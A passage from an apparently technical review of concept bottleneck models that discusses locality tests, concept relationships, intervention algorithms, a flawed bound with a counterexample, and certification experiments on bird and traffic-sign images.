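| COCO | CEM | 83.6% | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 83.3% | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The CUB result for the standard CBM is the study's strongest evidence about real images. Covering the part a concept refers to changed the concept's score by 0.113, barely more than the 0.107 change from covering an unrelated part. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail was no longer visible. Filling the circular masks with average colours instead of black gave similar results. Even large masks over the tail barely changed confident predictions about it. This agrees with the 2026 audit, which found that many concept scores came from the bird's head. Class-level labels are again a likely cause.

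The results for synthetic images complicate the study's wider conclusions. When a shape is hidden, a triangle and a square are equally likely, so the concept score should move from 0 or 1 to about 0.5. The standard CBM's scores moved by 0.500 on average when the mask covered the relevant shape, and by only 0.052 when it covered another shape. By this measure the model respects locality almost perfectly, yet its locality leakage was 1.0, the worst possible. The CEM and the ProbCBM did better on locality leakage, with 0.724 and 0.635, but their scores reacted almost as strongly to irrelevant masks as to relevant ones. The masking figures should be treated with some caution because the table's caption in the journal version says that masking was left out for synthetic images, although the table includes the figures.

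Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs, calling them "a potential panacea" for locality, while noting that problems persist. The bird results don't support this. Both models' scores barely changed under any mask, so the score for a tail concept was nearly the same with the tail hidden, which means it isn't local. They also point out that the ProbCBM separates relevant from irrelevant masks better than the standard CBM on COCO. This is true of the ratio (3 against 1.5), but the absolute gap is smaller (0.016 against 0.049).

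### Better labels

If class-level labels are a main cause, precise labels should help. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this with pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the label was the rank of the poker hand. They labelled every picture separately and used many different combinations of cards. They then used saliency maps to measure how much of the positive relevance (the influence in favour of a concept) fell on the right card. For most concepts, the share was between 70% and 80%. For a network trained without concept labels, it was between 30% and 40%, about what an even spread over the three cards would give.

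Furby and colleagues also made a version with class-level labels, in which each type of hand always contained the same three cards. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but the model no longer located the matching card for most concepts. The two and the four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could not learn which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and the model did locate it.

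The synthetic masking results of Raman and colleagues fit this account, since their shapes also had exact labels and appeared in varied combinations. Results on chest x-rays were more mixed. Furby and colleagues labelled 13 findings, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs, partly from automatically processed radiology reports. Even for the best concepts, slightly less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined. Labels for each image gave better results than class-level labels on some findings and worse results on others.

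### Teaching the model where to look

Other researchers have trained models to base each concept prediction on the relevant part of the image. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this without human concept labels in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*. They cut each image into patches and used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to estimate which concepts each patch shows. The model learns a typical visual pattern for each concept from these estimates, and a training penalty pushes the concept's score to rely on the patches that resemble that pattern.

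On CUB, the image area that most influenced the new model's prediction contained the right body part for 72% of concepts, compared with 65% and 54% for two earlier label-free models. On photographs of cars, the figures were 72%, 38% and 21%. This test somewhat favours the new model, because its training penalty acts on nearly the same maps that the test uses, so Jeon and colleagues also blacked out the relevant part. On CUB, the new model's concept score kept 79% of its value on average, compared with 87% and 90% for the other models. The lower figure is an improvement, but most of the score remained without the part it was supposed to measure. Jeon and colleagues add that the method inherits CLIP's biases, and that CLIP is not designed to pick out fine details.

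A stronger approach uses regions marked by people. In November 2026, *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced EA-CBM (evidence-aligned CBM), which computes a map of evidence over the image for each concept and averages the map to get the concept score. Three extra penalties use the marked regions during training, but afterwards the model needs only the image. The matching penalty ties the visual features in a region to the right concept. The grounding penalty encourages positive evidence inside the region and suppresses it outside. The perturbation penalty requires the score to fall more when the region is blurred than when another part of the same object is blurred.

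Yan and colleagues ran two tests. The first checks whether a 90-by-90-pixel window around the map's peak reaches the right part. This test is lenient, because the window covers about a sixth of the 224-pixel-wide image. The second removes the part and checks whether the score falls more than it does when an equally large area elsewhere on the object is removed. By chance, it would fall more about half the time. The table shows the results on CUB.

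| Model | Map peak near the right part | Score falls more when the right part is removed |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 47.2% | 67.7% |
| EA-CBM without region penalties | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| EA-CBM with matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| EA-CBM with perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| EA-CBM with all three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

Matching and grounding moved the saliency maps to the right place but did not make the scores depend more on the part. Perturbation made the scores depend more on the part without moving the maps there. One reason is that the features a modern image network computes at one location can include information from the rest of the image, so a map that peaks on the tail may reflect information from the head. This weakens any conclusion drawn from saliency maps alone, including the critical one of 2021 and the encouraging one from the playing cards.

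The full EA-CBM passed the removal test in 78% to 100% of cases across six datasets, compared with 51% to 83% for the CEM. The EA-CBM had an advantage because its training included a similar exercise, although the test filled the removed areas differently. It lost little accuracy, identifying 86.0% of species correctly on CUB, the highest of all the CBMs compared. When only 200 training images had concept labels and part locations, the map still peaked near the right part in 85.5% of cases, and accuracy fell by about one point.

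A model can use the relevant part of an image and still predict the concept incorrectly. On CUB, EA-CBM's mean average precision for concepts was 32%, the best result among the models compared. This metric measures how consistently images with a concept score higher than images without it, and a perfect score is 100%. EA-CBM also trains its concept scores jointly with the species label, which can allow leakage.

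## The 2024 study of relationships between concepts

Locality concerns one concept at a time, for example whether the "grey tail" score depends on the tail. In their 2024 ICML paper, Raman and colleagues studied pairs of concepts that tend to occur together, such as grey wings and grey tails in birds, or lung lesions and support devices in patients. They reasoned that a model that has learned such relationships should represent related concepts by similar vectors, so that "yellow head" is closer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail".

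### Comparing neighbours

A concept basis is the set of vectors by which a method represents its concepts, one vector per concept. To compare two bases B and B′, Raman and colleagues list each concept's t nearest neighbours in both and measure how far the lists differ:

$$\delta(B,B') = 1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{|N_B(j)\cap N_{B'}(j)|}{t}$$

Here k is the number of concepts and N_B(j) is the set of concepts nearest to concept j in basis B. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "grey tail" are "grey wing", "grey back" and "grey belly" in one basis, and "grey wing", "grey back" and "hooked bill" in the other. The two bases share two of the three neighbours, so the distance for this concept is 1/3.

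Four criteria use this distance. Stability is the overlap (one minus the distance) between bases from two training runs with different random starts. Robustness is the overlap between a normal basis and one learned after flipping 1% of the concept labels and adding slight noise to the images. Responsiveness is the distance between a normal basis and one learned from random labels and random pixels, and it should be large. Faithfulness is the overlap with a reference basis that records how each concept affects the predicted labels. For example, if "white body" and "white head" both make "pigeon" more likely, their vectors should be similar.

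Raman and colleagues compared four bases. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) takes a trained network and finds the direction in its internal activations that best separates images with a concept from images without it. For the CEM, they averaged each concept's vectors over all training images that show the concept. Concept2Vec learns from which concepts occur together, without using the images, much as word2vec learns word vectors from neighbouring words. The label basis involves no learning; each concept's vector has one entry per training image, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. They treated this basis as the ground truth and as an upper bound for the others.

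They used four datasets. In coloured MNIST, each of the ten handwritten digits always has its own colour, which gives ten digit concepts and ten colour concepts. They restricted dSprites, the images of simple shapes, to ten combinations of concepts. The other two were CUB, with its usual 112 concepts, and CheXpert, chest x-rays with 13 concepts taken from medical notes. The table shows the main results, where the best possible score is 1.

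| Basis | Digits and colours matched | CUB stability | CUB robustness | CUB faithfulness | dSprites stability | dSprites robustness | dSprites faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 100% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| CEM | 87% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Concept2Vec | 100% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Label basis | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

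In coloured MNIST, each digit always appears in the same colour, so a digit's nearest neighbour should be that colour. With the CEM, the nearest neighbour was correct for 87% ± 19% of concepts, so it must have been wrong for many concepts in some runs.

The results on CUB were much worse. Two random lists of three neighbours, drawn from the 111 other concepts, would overlap by about 0.03. The CEM's stability was 0.03 and TCAV's was 0.01, so training the same model twice gave neighbours that agreed no better than chance. On dSprites, TCAV and the CEM were moderately stable between runs, but a small disturbance changed most of their neighbours. Responsiveness was uninformative, because all four bases scored at least 0.97 on CUB and random vectors would too.

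### Co-occurrence as ground truth

The label basis is a questionable standard. It is perfectly stable because it has no random start. TCAV and the CEM are both more robust on dSprites, so it is not an upper bound. Its lead in faithfulness on CUB comes partly from the use of class-level labels. With these labels, a concept's effect on the predicted species mostly reflects which species have the concept, and the label basis contains almost the same information.

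Distances between the label vectors can also be misleading. Suppose two rare concepts each appear in 10 of 1,000 photographs, but never together. Their vectors differ in 20 entries. Suppose two common concepts each appear in 500 photographs, including 450 that contain both. Their vectors differ in 100 entries, so the rare concepts are closer by Euclidean distance even though they never occur together. Cosine similarity, which Raman and colleagues use in their later experiments, avoids this problem because it is 0 for the rare pair and 0.9 for the common pair.

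A deeper objection is that concepts that occur together in one dataset may not do so elsewhere. The digit 2 is not inherently red or green, and researchers originally coloured these digits to study models that wrongly rely on colour. A model that represented the digit and its colour clearly separately would score lower on this test but be better suited to recognising a 2 in a new colour.

A model may also represent a relationship between two concepts without placing their vectors close together. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes how CEMs and similar designs join the concept vectors end to end before predicting the label. The label predictor f therefore has separate weights for each concept and can combine "grey wing" with "grey tail" even if their vectors point in unrelated directions. The paper's own design builds one kind of relationship into the vectors,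 so that a concept's "present" vector contains information about its sub-concepts.

Raman and colleagues report an experiment in the appendix that supports this objection. They varied the share of coloured MNIST images in which digit and colour agreed, from 0% to 100%. The CEM's concept accuracy and label accuracy both rose with that share, so it did use the relationship. The CUB scores show that distances between a CEM's averaged vectors are an unreliable guide to which concepts are related, but not that the model ignores those relationships.

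### Filling in a grey tail

Raman and colleagues also use concept bases in interventions. When an expert corrects three concepts, an ordinary intervention changes only those three, while their basis-aided intervention also uses the expert's answers to estimate the remaining concepts.

Suppose an expert examines a bird and marks "grey wing" as present (1), "grey body" as present (1) and "grey head" as absent (0). The tail is still unknown. The algorithm looks up the distances from "grey tail" to the three supplied concepts in the basis, which might be 0.2 for the wing, 0.3 for the body and 0.8 for the head. It keeps the q nearest, here two, and averages their values:

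$$\hat c_{\text{tail}} = \frac{c_{\text{wing}} + c_{\text{body}}}{2} = \frac{1+1}{2} = 1$$

It then enters 1 for "grey tail" and runs f again. If the expert had marked the body as not grey, the estimate would have been 0.5. In this basic version, the estimate replaces the model's prediction for the tail, even if the tail is clearly visible.

The experiments used a modified version meant to rely on the model's prediction when no supplied concept is similar enough. With w as the average similarity, the paper gives the combined value as (1 − w) times the neighbours' average, plus the model's score. If the average is 1 and the model's score is 0.3, this formula gives 0.4 for very similar neighbours (w = 0.9) and 1.1 for dissimilar ones (w = 0.2). It therefore gives dissimilar neighbours more weight, the opposite of what the text describes, and 1.1 is not a valid probability. The formula is probably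 a misprint for w times the average plus (1 − w) times the score, which would give 0.93 and 0.44.

On CUB, the label basis improved a CEM's accuracy most when the expert had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concepts, because below that range there was too little to infer from and above it there were few concepts left to fill in. The TCAV and CEM bases lowered accuracy by up to 10% because they filled in missing concepts from unrelated ones. The label basis also helped more when the model had trained for less time. A model trained for 50 passes through the data and aided by the label basis did better than one trained for 100 passes without it. On CheXpert, interventions of any kind had little effect.

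The gain comes from a table of training labels, which a developer could attach to any CBM. The gain shows that relationships between concepts are useful for interventions, but it isn't evidence that a model has learned them.

Averaging also can't represent that two concepts exclude each other. Raman and colleagues mention such relationships as a motivation, with the example of inferring the value of "black body" from "white body". But if the expert has supplied only "white body", with value 1, the basic algorithm averages that single value and predicts that the body is black too. With the weighting that the text describes, two concepts that never occur together have a similarity of 0, so the algorithm keeps the model's score, which avoids the error but makes no use of the expert's answer. The problem was smaller in the CUB experiments because the expert corrected whole groups of mutually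 exclusive concepts at once.

Other designs handle mutually exclusive concepts directly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the scores within a group of such concepts add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi et al. (2024) adjust the remaining concepts after each correction and report that experts then need fewer corrections to reach a given accuracy.

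### When other concepts are enough

If a tail can be filled in from related concepts, a concept predictor can fill it in the same way without any expert. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) warned that a model could predict a concept accurately by using a correlated one as a proxy. Raman and colleagues tried to state this precisely as a theorem in the locality study.

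Suppose a predictor knows the values of some concepts perfectly and has to predict another, the target. Among the known concepts are s clues. A clue is a particular value of a known concept that occurs with probability at least β and, when it occurs, indicates the target's value correctly with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem states that some predictor using only the known concepts has an error of at most

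$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

Suppose five known concepts each appear in 40% of photographs, and when one of them appears, the tail is grey 95% of the time. With α = 0.05, β = 0.4 and s = 5, the bound is 0.05 + 0.6⁵, or about 0.13. With ten such concepts, it falls to about 0.056.

The proof constructs the predictor, which checks the clues in order, stops at the first one that occurs and gives the answer that clue indicates. If none occurs, it predicts "absent". The α covers wrong answers from clues, and (1 − β)^s is meant to cover cases where no clue occurs.

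The theorem is false as stated. The following counterexample is this reference's own and does not come from the paper. Suppose three known concepts all copy one fair coin flip, so they are all 1 or all 0. The target is 1 when they are 1, and a separate fair coin flip decides it when they are 0. Each known concept predicts the target perfectly when it equals 1, so α = 0, and this happens half the time, so β = 0.5. With s = 3, the theorem bounds the error at 0.5³ = 0.125. But the concepts are all 0 half the time, and any predictor is then wrong half the time, so the lowest possible error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, twice the bound.

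The proof fails because it multiplies the probabilities that each clue is missing, as if the known concepts were independent. If three known concepts always have the same value, knowing all three is no more informative than knowing one.

Independence alone does not make the bound hold. Suppose two independent known concepts are each 1 with probability 0.8. The target is 1 if both are 1, 0 if both are 0, and a fair coin flip if they differ. Each concept is then a clue with α = 0.1, and the bound is 0.1 + 0.2² = 0.14. But the concepts differ in 32% of cases, and any prediction is wrong in half of those, so the least possible error is 0.16, which exceeds the bound. The bound does hold if the concepts are independent and each clue also remains at least 1 − α reliable in cases where all earlier clues are missing.

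With a single clue (s = 1), the theorem needs neither assumption, so it still shows that one strongly correlated concept can be enough to predict another. Without the assumptions, however, it doesn't guarantee that additional correlated concepts keep reducing the error. The independence assumption is unrealistic for birds, because grey wings, grey backs and grey bellies tend to occur together. The theorem also proves only that such a predictor exists, so experiments are needed to establish whether training produces one.

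### Open and hidden inference

The two studies seem to conflict over whether models should use the relationships between a bird's parts. In the locality study, Raman and colleagues found that models predicted a covered tail's colour from the body or head, and called this "undesirable". In the ICML study, they faulted models for failing to represent the relationship between wing and tail, and designed an algorithm that relies on that relationship.

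The two positions are compatible if the relationship between concepts is kept out of the concept score. A model could report that the tail is not visible, and separately that it is probably grey because the wing and body are grey. The user then knows the basis for the estimate and can reject it for an unusual bird. A user who sees only a score of 0.95 for "grey tail" cannot tell that it was inferred from the wing.

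Hidden inference can also make the same evidence count twice. Suppose a grey wing and a grey tail are independent signs, each making one species four times as likely as another. Together they make it 16 times as likely. If the model copies the tail score from the wing score, the evidence supports only a factor of four, but a user who takes the two scores as separate evidence will assume 16.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from November 2026, shows how a model can use relationships between concepts explicitly. The model learns typical combinations of concepts, called profiles, and estimates how well each fits an image. When an expert corrects a concept, the model reweights the profiles using Bayes' rule, then uses the new weights to update every other concept.

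Suppose a model has two equally likely profiles. In the dark one, the probabilities of a black wing, a black tail and a white tail are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. In the pale one, they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Before any correction, the probability of a black tail is 0.5 and of a white tail 0.425. When the expert confirms a black wing, the weight of the dark profile rises to 0.9. The probability of a black tail rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the probability of a white tail falls to 0.125. Unlike averaging neighbours, this method can use one concept as evidence against another.

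Adding profiles to a CEM raised its accuracy on CUB, averaged over all stages of correction, from 87.5% to 99.3%. CUB is unusually favourable because its concepts are labelled by class. Its 200 species can have at most 200 different combinations of concepts, so a few corrections may identify the right one. On the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets, the standard version with profiles beat the best earlier model it was compared with by only 1.5 and 2.6 percentage points.

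Modelling relationships did not cause leakage in the paper's tests. In one test, the concept labels were shuffled between images before training, so they carried no information about the image or its class. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance on this test. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the new model's accuracy was 1%, while a label-free CBM reached 65%. The test doesn't check which part of the image each concept score comes from.

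Open inference can still spread mistakes. When 20% of the simulated expert's answers on CUB were wrong and the model treated every answer as correct, its average accuracy was 82.3%, slightly below the 83.0% of a model without profiles. When it allowed for errors and compared each answer with the others, its accuracy rose to 93.7%.

### Birds with unfamiliar combinations

Hidden inference is most harmful when familiar parts occur in new combinations. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What You See Is What You Certify* using FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 classes is a unique combination of five parts, such as beak, wing and tail. They left ten classes out of training, but every variant of every part still appeared in the remaining classes. The models predicted the parts, and a separate, correct table listed the parts of all 50 classes. If the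 predicted parts matched exactly one class, the system certified that class. Otherwise, it abstained.

When the jointly trained CBM certified a class for a bird from the ten new classes, it was wrong 93% of the time, compared with 94% for the CEM. The CBM predicted each part with 94% to 99% accuracy on familiar classes, but its accuracy for tails fell to 26% on new ones. It often predicted a familiar combination in place of an unfamiliar one, and the familiar combination then matched the wrong class in the table.

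Ngo and colleagues also built a system that predicts each part from its own crop of the image and can report that a part is not visible. Its certificates for new classes were wrong 0.4% of the time, and it certified more images (52% against 46%). In one example, the tail was missing and the remaining parts fitted two classes, so the system abstained, while the joint CBM predicted a tail and certified the wrong class.

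Hidden inference between parts explains only some of the difference. To measure it, the researchers counted how often a model mistook a part for the variant that usually accompanies another part, then covered that other part and counted again. Covering it lowered the rate of these mistakes by 5.5 percentage points for the joint CBM and didn't lower it for the system with crops. The training labels also mattered, because the standard models had learned to predict parts that the images didn't show. Training the joint CBM only on visible parts, and ignoring its predictions for parts that a separate detector couldn't find, reduced its share of wrong certificates to 60%.

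The crops lowered accuracy on familiar classes to 60.5%, compared with 69.6% for the joint CBM. They were also far less effective on photographs of traffic signs, where the share of wrong certificates for new combinations fell only from 99.8% to 67%. Most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms.

The table of classes is itself an explicit set of relationships, and the system depends on its accuracy. When Ngo and colleagues replaced 5% of the table's entries with wrong variants, the share of wrong certificates rose from 0.5% to 4.4%. At 30%, it reached 38%.
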